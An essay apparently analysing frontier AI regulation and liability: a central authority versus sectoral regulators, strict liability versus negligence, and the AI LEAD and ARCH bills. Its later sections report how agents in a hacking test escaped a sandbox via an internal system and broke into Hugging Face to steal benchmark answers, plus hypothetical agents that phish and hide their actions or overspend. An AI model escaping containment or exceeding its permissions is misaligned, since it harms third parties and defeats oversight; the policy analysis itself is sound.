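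In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an essay by oliritchie, urges a government led by Andy Burnham to keep that promise. It proposes a new regulator to enforce safety commitments that most frontier companies have already made voluntarily, including testing before deployment. Sectoral regulators would continue to supervise how people use the models. The essay compares this with road safety, where the law regulates both how people drive and whether cars have seatbelts.

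One objection is that Britain might lose access to the best models and gain little safety, since a pandemic that began with a model in another country would still reach Britain. The essay replies that access doesn't help much if attack is easier than defence, and that Britain can keep some harms out. It could, for example, refuse a model that is easily persuaded to have sexual conversations with children.

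The essay also presents the June shutdown, which cut off British users, as a loss of sovereignty. This is a weaker argument for a regulator, because a British authority could block a foreign model but could not make Washington allow British users access to one.

### The case for a dedicated body

A single general-purpose model may serve hospitals, banks, schools and car companies. If its safeguards are easy to get round, each sector's regulator has the same problem, and only the developer can fix it properly. A central authority could issue one order to the developer, whereas regulators in a purely sectoral system would demand the fix from thousands of customers who can't retrain the model.

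Ball (2025), a critic of central regulation, accepts much of this argument. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 frauds in a day. If the law regulates only uses of AI, the police must pursue each fraud while the developer has little duty to prevent the next one.

AI specialists are also scarce. If ten agencies each hired 20 people to test frontier models, they would need 200 specialists and would duplicate much of each other's work. One team of 60 could study the models more deeply and share its results. The agencies would still need some of their own AI staff, because a specialist in language models may know little about cancer screening.

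The strongest argument for a dedicated body is that sectoral regulators can miss models that are not yet products. The FDA gets involved when a company develops something for medical use, and the DMV when a company wants to put a car on the road. A model that escapes its developer's control during internal research belongs to no sector. The Hugging Face break-in showed that an AI system can cause harm before any sectoral regulator has a reason to examine it.

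### Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms"

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* proposes a single expert federal agency, modeled on the FDA and with some independence from politics. Tutt compares complex algorithms to drugs because outsiders can't easily tell how either will behave, and a later injury may be hard to trace to its cause. Tutt therefore argues that lawsuits and criminal prosecutions won't be enough. The agency could classify algorithms, set performance standards, require disclosure, and demand approval before sale for the most dangerous algorithms.

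The comparison with drugs fails when it comes to clinical trials. A company tests a blood-pressure pill on patients with a known condition, at a stated dose, and then sells the same chemical. An AI developer may change its model after the test, and Ball notes that developers release small updates almost weekly. Customers also connect models to new tools and use them for purposes nobody tested. A trial showing that a model teaches chemistry well would provide little evidence about whether it could break into a power company's computers.

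Supporters of Tutt's idea can reply that an authority could test for particular dangers, such as the ability to find and exploit software flaws, without testing every use, much as toxicologists test a chemical without knowing everywhere it will end up. The FDA's advance approval of planned changes also offers a way to handle updates.

Testing is more useful for finding danger than for proving safety. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or an extra tool. The authority should therefore be able to withdraw approval when new evidence appears.

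### Objections to a central authority

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. Ball argues that this can happen without corruption, because regulators of a complex technology depend on companies for information and gradually defer to their judgment. Ball adds that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. This is only partly reassuring, since OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023. An authority can reduce its dependence on companies by running its own tests and publishing the reasons for its decisions. Sectoral regulators face the same danger, and those without AI specialists may depend even more on what companies tell them.

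Ball is more concerned about other lobbies. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may all lose work to AI, and a central regulator would give them one place to ask for restrictions. They might, for instance, persuade it to require a licensed professional to review every AI answer that competes with their work. Ball believes elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

The best reply to Ball's objection is to keep the authority's remit narrow. If it can restrict a model only because of catastrophic risk, as under the July version of FRONTIER, lawyers can't use it to protect their fees. The objection applies much more strongly to the agency that Verma and colleagues propose, which would certify AI systems for public use across the whole economy.

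A president could also use a licensing authority to punish an unfriendly company or reward a loyal one. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to extend the June controls to other models with similar cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the controls. This doesn't prove that the order was political. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*, reports an official's view that the company's response to the concerns led to the order.

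But the government acted without a dedicated authority, so refusing to create one does not remove the danger. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the letter had required no review by other departments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. A statute could require written findings, equal treatment of similar models and a quick court appeal. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process.

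The authority's leadership also needs protection. Verma and colleagues want their agency to be independent like the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve for up to 14 years, but they would give members of the agency's review board terms of only two to four years. A president could replace most of the board within one term in office.

Rules may also stay fixed while the technology changes. Ball points to models trained to reason through problems step by step, which some computing thresholds missed even though the models were plainly at the frontier. A statute can avoid this by setting broad duties and letting the authority revise the technical details. The DMV's permits, for example, let officials restrict Waymo's freeway driving without first rewriting the state's regulations.

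Money may be harder to secure than legal power. Ball cites the export-control bureau as a warning because it had bipartisan support but too little funding and outdated computer systems. In July 2026 the bureau was asking to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. An AI authority could charge developers fees, as the FDA does with drug companies, but fees would raise the same doubts about independence as the FINRA model.

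A new regulator may also duplicate existing duties and keep small companies out. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it, while one with $50 million would spend 10 percent. The authority can reduce this burden by exempting small developers from the costliest duties, as several of the bills do, and by accepting reports that companies already prepare for other regulators. An exempt start-up will still face the burden when it grows.

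### Narayanan and Kapoor on licensing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to licensing even by a well-run authority. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat licences as part of "nonproliferation", which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that governments will find this harder to enforce as training becomes cheaper, and that nonproliferation could leave society dependent on a few companies, so that one flaw might affect very many users. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the systems an attacker would target.

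They also doubt that anyone can make a model safe in isolation. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a shoe advertisement from an attempt to steal passwords. An email provider has more of that context and can block the message.

Kaplan's figures on computing power support the point about enforcement. But a licence that only delays the spread of a capability can still be useful, because resilience takes time to build. Anthropic's limited release of its first Mythos model, for example, gave selected organisations a chance to repair their software. The email example is also less persuasive for a model that evades its developer's control, because the danger then comes from the model's own behaviour. Licensing is therefore easier to defend for a few severe dangers than as a general test of whether AI is safe.

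### Hybrid designs

A central testing body could support existing regulators without replacing them. If a company used a general-purpose model to build a tool for emergency departments, the central body would test the model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The FDA would receive the results and check whether the tool correctly identified urgent patients. If the developer changed the model substantially, the central body would alert the FDA, which could decide whether the tool needed another review.

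The US government already has a rough version of this arrangement. When lawmakers asked whether the export-control bureau had analyzed the Anthropic models itself, Kessler answered that CAISI assesses such risks. The bureau then uses its legal powers. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could publish the technical features that make a model subject to controls, so that every developer knows them in advance. Congress might also have to settle whether remote access counts as an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export-control law, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

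Britain could give testing and enforcement to different bodies. The essay by oliritchie proposes keeping AISI separate from the new regulator and limiting the information they share, because companies might stop cooperating with AISI if its findings could lead to penalties. But a regulator that can't see the test results may miss the danger they reveal. If the law made testing compulsory, AISI would depend less on companies' goodwill and could pass on serious findings while keeping trade secrets and minor faults confidential.

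Ball, like Freedman, would instead rely on competing private verifiers. They could try different methods, and a captured or outdated verifier would not control the whole industry. A public supervisor would still have to recognise poor testing, so the government would need to hire some of the scarce specialists under this design too.

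## The case for and against strict liability

Some dangerous AI models will probably get through testing, no matter who does it, and the people they hurt will want compensation. In the United States, those people can already sue under tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explained in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that tort law covers risky activities by default. An AI developer therefore owes the public reasonable care even if Congress passes no AI legislation.

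The three saw tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core problem of frontier AI and should be strict. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group with its own model bill, would add strict liability to existing claims to give developers a strong reason to make models safe before release.

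### Care and activity

The main economic argument comes from Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which compares how well the two rules reduce accident losses. If courts can tell what reasonable care is, both rules make people careful. A driver takes care under negligence to avoid being liable, and under strict liability to have fewer accidents to pay for.

Even careful drivers hit some pedestrians. Under negligence they don't pay for those accidents, so they have no financial reason to consider them when deciding whether to drive. Under strict liability they pay for every accident, so they make a trip only if it is worth more to them than the harm it can be expected to cause. The same applies to businesses. Taxi companies would raise their fares to cover compensation for injured pedestrians, and people would take fewer taxis.

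Economists distinguish between the level of care (how carefully somebody drives) and the level of activity (how much they drive). For an AI developer, the level of activity includes whether to release a model and how many agents to run inside the company.

An invented example shows the difference. A company can earn $15 million by releasing a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 billion of harm. Testing costs $10 million and cuts that chance to 0.4 percent. The table covers the case in which courts treat an untested release as negligent and the company can pay any damages.

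| Invented figures, in $ million | Release untested | Release after testing | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings minus cost of testing | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Expected harm to other people | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Company's result under negligence | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Company's result under strict liability | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Result for society | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Result for society if outsiders gain $6 million | 1 | 3 | 0 |

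Testing is worthwhile because it costs $10 million and prevents $12 million of expected harm. Under negligence, the company tests the model, releases it and nets $5 million, while the public bears the remaining $8 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company must count that $8 million as its own cost, so it would lose $3 million by releasing the tested model and decides not to. If nobody else benefits from the model, this is the better outcome.

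Now suppose the release would also bring $6 million of benefits to people who pay the company nothing, such as researchers who learn from the model. The release would then be worth a net $3 million to society. But the company can't collect the $6 million, so under strict liability it still expects to lose $3 million and doesn't release the model. Negligence now leads to the better decision, but only because accident victims in effect subsidise the release. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, warns that officials can use a lenient negligence rule in this way to favour activities they like.

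Shavell's argument is weaker when the victims are customers. If diners know how likely a restaurant is to give them food poisoning, they can weigh that risk along with the price when choosing where to eat, and negligence works well enough. Strangers harmed by a business never had that choice. *The case for AI liability* (Weil 2025) makes the same point about AI. Users who are harmed can switch to a competitor, but third parties have no market power over the developer. If an escaped agent destroys a hospital's records, for example, the hospital may never have bought anything from the company that built the agent.

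The 1980 model also leaves out the cost of lawsuits and assumes that everyone is risk-neutral. When victims' behaviour also affects the risk of accidents, Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both injurers and victims to choose the best level of activity. Pedestrians who know that drivers will always compensate them may walk along busy roads too often, and a business that expects full compensation may connect too many of its systems to AI agents. Strict liability is still the better choice if restraining the injurer's activity matters more than restraining the victim's. This is probably true of frontier AI, because one release can affect millions of people who can do little to protect themselves.

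### Can a release itself be negligent?

Weil argues that negligence cases are too narrow to cover the most important decisions. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to treat AI similarly, checking whether a developer used established safety techniques but not whether anyone should have built such a model.

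Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gives the fullest defence of negligence liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court similarly ruled in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anybody to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had answered a lawsuit by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

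If a court applied this reasoning to the example, it would compare the $8 million of remaining harm with the company's $5 million gain and find even the tested release unreasonable. It could also count the $6 million of outside benefits and find the release reasonable, which strict liability would not allow. In practice, a jury would have to estimate a 0.4 percent risk after the disaster had happened. Ramakrishnan's cases show that courts can punish an outrageous release, but courts are unlikely to penalize one whose harm only slightly exceeds its benefits.

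### The test for an abnormally dangerous activity

A US court could impose strict liability without a new law by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Courts often follow the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the common law from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The Second Restatement, from the 1970s, lists six factors for identifying such activities: the degree of risk, the likely severity of the harm, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether the location is suitable, and whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community.

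The evidence on the first two factors became stronger in 2026. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, points to the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in and at least three others. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. The stolen data, answers to a benchmark, was fairly harmless, but Porcaro notes that the next target might be more sensitive. Critics of strict liability had argued earlier that courts singled out dynamite and wild animals only after these had hurt people and everybody agreed they were dangerous. The break-ins weaken that argument with respect to cyberattacks, but experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

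On the third factor, Porcaro compares advanced AI to blasting because AI safeguards will never be perfect. But Porcaro says that OpenAI tested its model with few safeguards, so the incident is poor evidence about the risk that remains after reasonable care. A victim might well win an ordinary negligence claim. A break-in despite the best available precautions would be much better evidence for strict liability.

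The fourth factor, whether the activity is common, depends on how a court describes the activity. In an earlier paper, Weil argues that training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous capabilities will soon spread to many developers. A court might also consider how many people use the models. Few companies supply electricity, but a court can regard electricity supply as common because almost every home depends on it.

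In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) accepts that strict liability should apply only to dangerous activities. He argues that courts should not consider whether the activity is also uncommon, because a dangerous activity doesn't become less harmful when more people take it up.

Explosives are safer in a desert than in a city, but location matters less for a model that can reach computers anywhere. Still, testing a hacking agent with a live internet connection is roughly like blasting next to a school. The sixth factor, value to the community, is the hardest for supporters of strict liability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

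The newer Third Restatement no longer considers the activity's location or value. Its test is whether the activity is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Porcaro concedes that the emphasis on physical harm is a problem, because most AI break-ins so far have involved data. The condition that everyone takes reasonable care is also a problem, since a criminal who misuses a model is not taking care. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to sellers of dangerous items such as guns, as opposed to the people who use them.

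The doctrine therefore fits some AI accidents much better than others. If a developer's own agent escaped from a test and shut down a water plant, the developer itself would be carrying out the dangerous activity, and the harm could be physical. If a customer used a released model to steal money, the claim would be much weaker.

Weil does not expect courts to reach strict liability by applying the existing test mechanically, and says that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a substantial innovation. One group of critics took this as an admission that AI was very unlikely to qualify, but Weil rejected that description. Weil argues that the reasons behind the doctrine support extending it, and that courts should do so if they become convinced that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

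A legislature could skip the test and declare certain AI capabilities abnormally dangerous, but it would still have to say which ones. Ramakrishnan gives three examples: a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, and one that finds flaws in simple code. The first is clearly the most dangerous, but there is no obvious point at which the danger becomes abnormal. Ramakrishnan argues that anyone drawing the line would have to weigh risks and benefits, which courts already do in negligence cases.

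### Judging care and proving fault

Supporters of strict liability also doubt that courts can determine what reasonable care means for a technology that changes so quickly. Porcaro argues that judges and juries would have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide a negligence case, and that strict liability would spare them from doing so.

Courts already decide technical cases, such as those about the design of chainsaws or the quality of medical treatment, with the help of expert witnesses. Ramakrishnan adds that they don't need to understand every step inside a model, just as they don't need neuroscience to decide whether a driver was careless. They can look at the company's policies, its decision to release the model and its accident rate. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that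 fact alone.

Getting evidence is a more serious difficulty, because the developer holds the test results and internal messages. Suppose victims in the invented example could prove that the company had skipped the test in only one case out of four. Under negligence, an untested release would then cost the company $5 million in expected damages and net $10 million, twice as much as a tested release. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the company had skipped the test, so the company would gain nothing by hiding the omission.

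Victims must also show that the carelessness caused the injury. If a model gives harmful advice after too little testing, the victim must show that more testing would have prevented the injury. Weil regards this burden as a major reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that judges often relax the requirement. In a 1998 case, a federal appeals court accepted that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.

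Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer carelessness when a model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide. In a stronger version, which other critics of strict liability also favour, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. This would solve most of the problem in the one-in-four example, since the company would need to produce records of a test that never took place. It would not make a careful developer pay for the harm that remains, so Shavell's argument about activity would still apply.

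Even under strict liability, a victim has to prove which model caused the harm. This is harder if the attacker ran an open-weight copy than if the developer hosted the model and kept logs. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could therefore encourage developers to release models in less traceable ways, whereas under negligence a court could treat such a release as careless. This argument is only partly convincing, because a victim who can't identify the model will normally lose under either rule.

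Negligence suits can also reveal hidden conduct. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Under strict liability, the family would not have to prove carelessness, so it would have less reason to investigate, although evidence of serious misconduct could still increase the damages. A drawback of both rules is that a company that tests for dangers creates records its opponents can later use in court.

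### Misuse and benefits to outsiders

Strict liability for all misuse would lead to strange results. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Under this rule, the developer would owe the victim compensation even though the model had only taught programming well.

Strict liability could also change what models tell people. Many users who ask about the safe dose of a common medicine need the answer, but a few may use it to harm themselves. A developer that has to pay for every such injury may make its model refuse far too often. The developer may also sell to businesses instead of offering a consumer chatbot, since employees are less likely to ask such questions.

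Shavell proposes combining strict liability with subsidies to account for benefits to outsiders. In the invented example, a $6 million grant for the release would turn the company's $3 million loss into a $3 million gain. Weil likewise suggests grants, tax credits or prizes for the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan objects that even a generously subsidised company would save money by making its model refuse the question about medicine. The government would have to subsidise individual kinds of answers, which no agency could realistically do. The objection is persuasive for everyday advice, but much less so for a decision about whether to release a model.

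Some AI accidents involve no misuse. Weil gives the example of a user who asks an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities, and then hides what it has done. The user has behaved reasonably, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have stopped the agent. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make the developer pay in such cases. Ramakrishnan is open to a narrow form of strict liability for egregious malfunctions, so the two sides are closer on this kind of conduct than their general positions suggest.

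It is less clear who should pay when the user has given an agent broad instructions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would use the record of the interaction to find where the agent exceeded its instructions and divide responsibility accordingly. The record would also help under strict liability, because a court might reduce the developer's share if it showed that the user had told the agent to spend whatever it took.

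### Fairness, innovation and disagreement about risk

Some people who take catastrophic AI risk seriously still oppose strict liability. Some critics argued that it is unfair to make a developer pay regardless of its precautions when nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's behaviour. They compared this with indirect discrimination, where most legal systems let the accused party justify its conduct. One weakness of the comparison is that after an accident nobody could have prevented, somebody innocent has to bear the loss, and the developer at least chose to run the risk and expected to profit from it.

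The same critics doubted that strict liability would stop companies from pursuing something as lucrative as AI, and thought that imposing duties of care could make them just as cautious. They expected judges to reintroduce fault anyway, as judges have done in product liability by asking whether a product was defective. They also gave strict liability less than a 15 percent chance of success, partly because the European Commission had chosen a fault-based approach in its draft AI Liability Directive. As *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes, the EU abandoned that directive in early 2025, so the fault-based approach did not succeed there either.

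Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas made a broader objection in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, published in AI Frontiers in June 2025. Frazier argued that relying heavily on tort law might be premature while the technology is poorly understood and social norms are still forming, and that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in ways they did not intend. Frazier also worried about conflicting state rules and supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

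In a reply that the Institute for Law & AI republished, Weil argues that the same uncertainty supports liability. Regulators have to agree on the size of a risk before they can set a sensible standard, but a court can wait and make a company pay for harm that has occurred. Weil also argues that strict liability avoids a patchwork of state rules because it requires companies to pay for harm rather than comply with specific rules.

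Both arguments are too optimistic. Strict liability encourages precautions only if the company takes the risk seriously. If the developer in the example believed that its untested model had a 0.1 percent chance of causing the disaster, it would expect to pay only $2 million and would skip the $10 million test. Negligence has the same weakness. An authority, however, could order the test whatever the company believed. States with strict liability could also disagree about which harms and companies it covers.

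Weil thinks people exaggerate the threat to innovation. If AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, companies will still invest in it even if they have to pay for the harm it causes, just as power stations can operate while paying for pollution. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that special liability rules for AI will discourage people from using it and favour large organisations over start-ups and nonprofits. Kahn adds that strict liability could hold back open-source AI and push developers into their customers' lines of business, presumably because a company that pays for its customers' mistakes would rather run the service itself. Like concerns about the cost of complying with a regulator, these are more convincing for small developers than for the largest companies.

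### Evidence from other industries

Vaccines are the best-known cautionary example about liability. Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits probably drove some vaccines off the US market or reduced their production. In 1986 Congress shielded manufacturers from many claims and set up a compensation fund, financed by a tax on vaccines. According to research that Ramakrishnan cites, vaccine research then flourished, several new products won approval and prices partly stabilised. Other things changed over the same period, including the science, so these gains can't all be attributed to the shield. Vaccines also have unusually large benefits for third parties, because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect others.

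A 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which Ramakrishnan also cites, found that private lawyers had directly helped to start car recalls by investigating defects. This supports the use of lawsuits, since it shows that the threat of paying damages can make products safer. But Reynolds argued that lawyers investigate more when they have to show what was wrong with a design, which favours a rule closer to negligence.

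Ramakrishnan also cites several studies in which damage to a company's reputation deterred misconduct more than the financial penalty did. One of them concerns criminal fraud, so it may have little bearing on accidents that happen despite reasonable care. None of this evidence compares strict liability with negligence in the same industry, so it can't show how many harmful or useful AI releases strict liability would prevent.

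## What a victim would have to prove under each proposed law

A claim for damages has six parts. The law must allow the claimant to sue, the harm must be of a kind the law recognises, and the defendant must have caused it. Most rules also require proof of carelessness or a defect. The defendant can then raise defences, and if those defences fail, the court decides on a remedy. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a claim can still fail on any of the other parts.

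The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a good case for comparing the proposals because both companies have published accounts of it.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could hack. The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks based on real software flaws, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access, and disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

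A technical report by OpenAI describes how the agents got out. In May, agents unexpectedly used Artifactory, a software system inside OpenAI's network, to communicate with one another. In early July, agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. They then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw in it to leave the sandbox and reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, partly by using other organisations' publicly exposed credentials. The research model did most of this. The agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, Willison writes.

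Hugging Face announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an AI agent system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models on its platform but was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data. It went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and later contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page report on the attack, according to Fortune (2026).

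Suppose Hugging Face spent $2 million investigating the breach and replacing its credentials, and wants OpenAI to pay. The sum is invented, but these kinds of costs are typical after a break-in.

### A negligence claim under existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would make AI safer than new rules would. But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents show who pays for damage done by a rogue agent, or how careful a developer has to be. In many cases the developer and the customer who gave the agent its instructions will blame each other. Hugging Face would not face that dispute, because OpenAI both built and operated these agents.

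Hugging Face would first have to show that OpenAI was careless, and it has good evidence. Agents had misused Artifactory twice before the breach. OpenAI writes that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, so a suitable precaution already existed. In its defence, OpenAI could point out that it had isolated the test, that nobody knew about the flaw, and that a test of hacking ability is meaningless if the model refuses to hack. The strength of the claim would depend on what the staff knew. If they knew in early July that agents had caused the outage but continued the tests without better monitoring, a jury could easily find them careless.

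The claimant must also show that the harm was foreseeable. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that AI systems produce outcomes that their developers cannot fully anticipate. OpenAI probably could not use this as a defense, because courts generally ask whether a company could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. A break-in is an obvious danger of testing models on their ability to break into computers.

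Hugging Face's biggest difficulty may be the type of loss it suffered. In many US states, a negligence claimant can't recover purely financial losses without also suffering an injury or property damage, though there are exceptions, such as when the two parties had a special relationship. The agents copied data but left the public models intact, so a court might decide that the $2 million loss is purely financial and dismiss the claim, however careless OpenAI had been.

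The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue for the cost of responding to a break-in. But it requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The Act also rules out claims for negligent software design. Hugging Face would thus have to prove intent to recover its loss under the Act, and its other claim, which does not require intent, may not cover that loss.

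Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the common law is flexible enough to deal with AI agents, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Ramakrishnan's proposal is one way to adapt the common law. It would let a claimant reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort. Hugging Face could then rely on the break-in, but would still have to show that its loss was of a kind the law compensates.

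If a jury found Hugging Face 20 percent responsible because of weaknesses in its own security, courts in most states would reduce the $2 million to $1.6 million. Each side in a US lawsuit also normally pays its own lawyers, which makes a modest claim against a rich company unattractive.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers, and it covers almost any AI system, large or small. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so the $2 million would count as harm.

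The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* gives a claimant four ways to win:

- The developer designed the system carelessly.
- The developer failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it.

Only a claim based on a dangerous defect is strict, meaning that the developer would have to pay even if it had "exercised all possible care". For every kind of claim, the claimant would have to prove that the carelessness, broken promise or defect was a proximate cause of the harm, or one connected closely enough to it for the law to hold the developer responsible.

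Hugging Face could not easily use the strict liability claim, because OpenAI had never sold or distributed the research model. The same fact would also hinder a claim for careless design. The bill defines design to include training and testing, but the claimant would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design was available "at the time of sale or distribution". If a customer had been running a released agent, OpenAI's product guardrails would be excellent evidence of an alternative. A court might stretch the bill to cover an internal test, but the bill's sponsors were clearly thinking about products.

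It is also unclear whether Hugging Face could sue. The bill's definition of a claimant includes companies, and a heading refers to "harm to business or consumer", but the section that creates the right to sue lists only the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. An attorney general could seek a court order, and the US attorney general could seek a civil penalty, but the section provides for damages "on behalf of individuals". Congress could fix this by adding a few words.

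Other parts of the bill would help victims. If an accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, a court could infer a defect without proof of what exactly was wrong. A system that breached a safety regulation would automatically count as defective with respect to the risk the regulation addressed, whereas compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favour. Developers could not use contracts to waive claims or unreasonably limit their liability, and a successful claimant could recover legal fees.

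Victims would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause. Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, so the date of the breach would not prevent a suit. OpenAI could object that this is unfair because it could not have taken account of a law that did not exist. That objection is stronger against the strict liability claim than against a claim for carelessness, which state law already allows in principle.

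### The ARCH Act

The ARCH Act is a model bill for state legislatures that the Future of Life Institute wrote in 2026. It classifies developing, training and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would settle the debate over whether the common-law test applies. A victim would not have to prove carelessness or a defect.

But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* applies only if a model causes a catastrophe, which means at least one of the following:

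- 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of something else whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state

Deaths and injuries can come from a single event or from everything one developer's models do over 12 months. Property damage is also added up over 12 months.

The Hugging Face breach was far below these thresholds. Hugging Face could argue that many companies depend on its platform, but the agents did not significantly disrupt it. If the agents had tampered with a popular model and shut down hospitals across a state, the act would probably apply. A hospital would have to show that the agents' model met the act's definition of a frontier model, that its developer had used more than 10^26 operations for a training run, and that the agents' model had caused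 the shutdown and the hospital's loss.

A high threshold keeps strict liability from applying to everyday mistakes, but it can also make one victim's claim depend on other victims' losses. Suppose an attack costs ten companies $110 million each, or $1.1 billion in total. If a court decides that one company's loss had a different cause, the total falls to $990 million, below the threshold. The other nine can then no longer use the act, even though their own losses haven't changed. They could still sue for negligence, because the act leaves other claims in place.

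The threshold also weakens the incentive to prevent smaller accidents. A developer whose agents break into fifty companies a year without causing a catastrophe would owe nothing under this act. A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Victims of smaller accidents could sue under it, but they would have to prove a defect.

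If a catastrophe occurs, the ARCH Act's other terms strongly favour the victim. All frontier developers that contributed to the model, for example by training the base model or substantially fine-tuning it, are jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full sum from any one of them. That developer could then recover shares from the others according to how much each had contributed to the harm. The act excludes companies whose contribution was too remote for any reasonable jury to call it a proximate cause.

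Under the ARCH Act, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. For example, OpenAI describes its models' actions in the July accident as an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve the test, but that would not affect liability.

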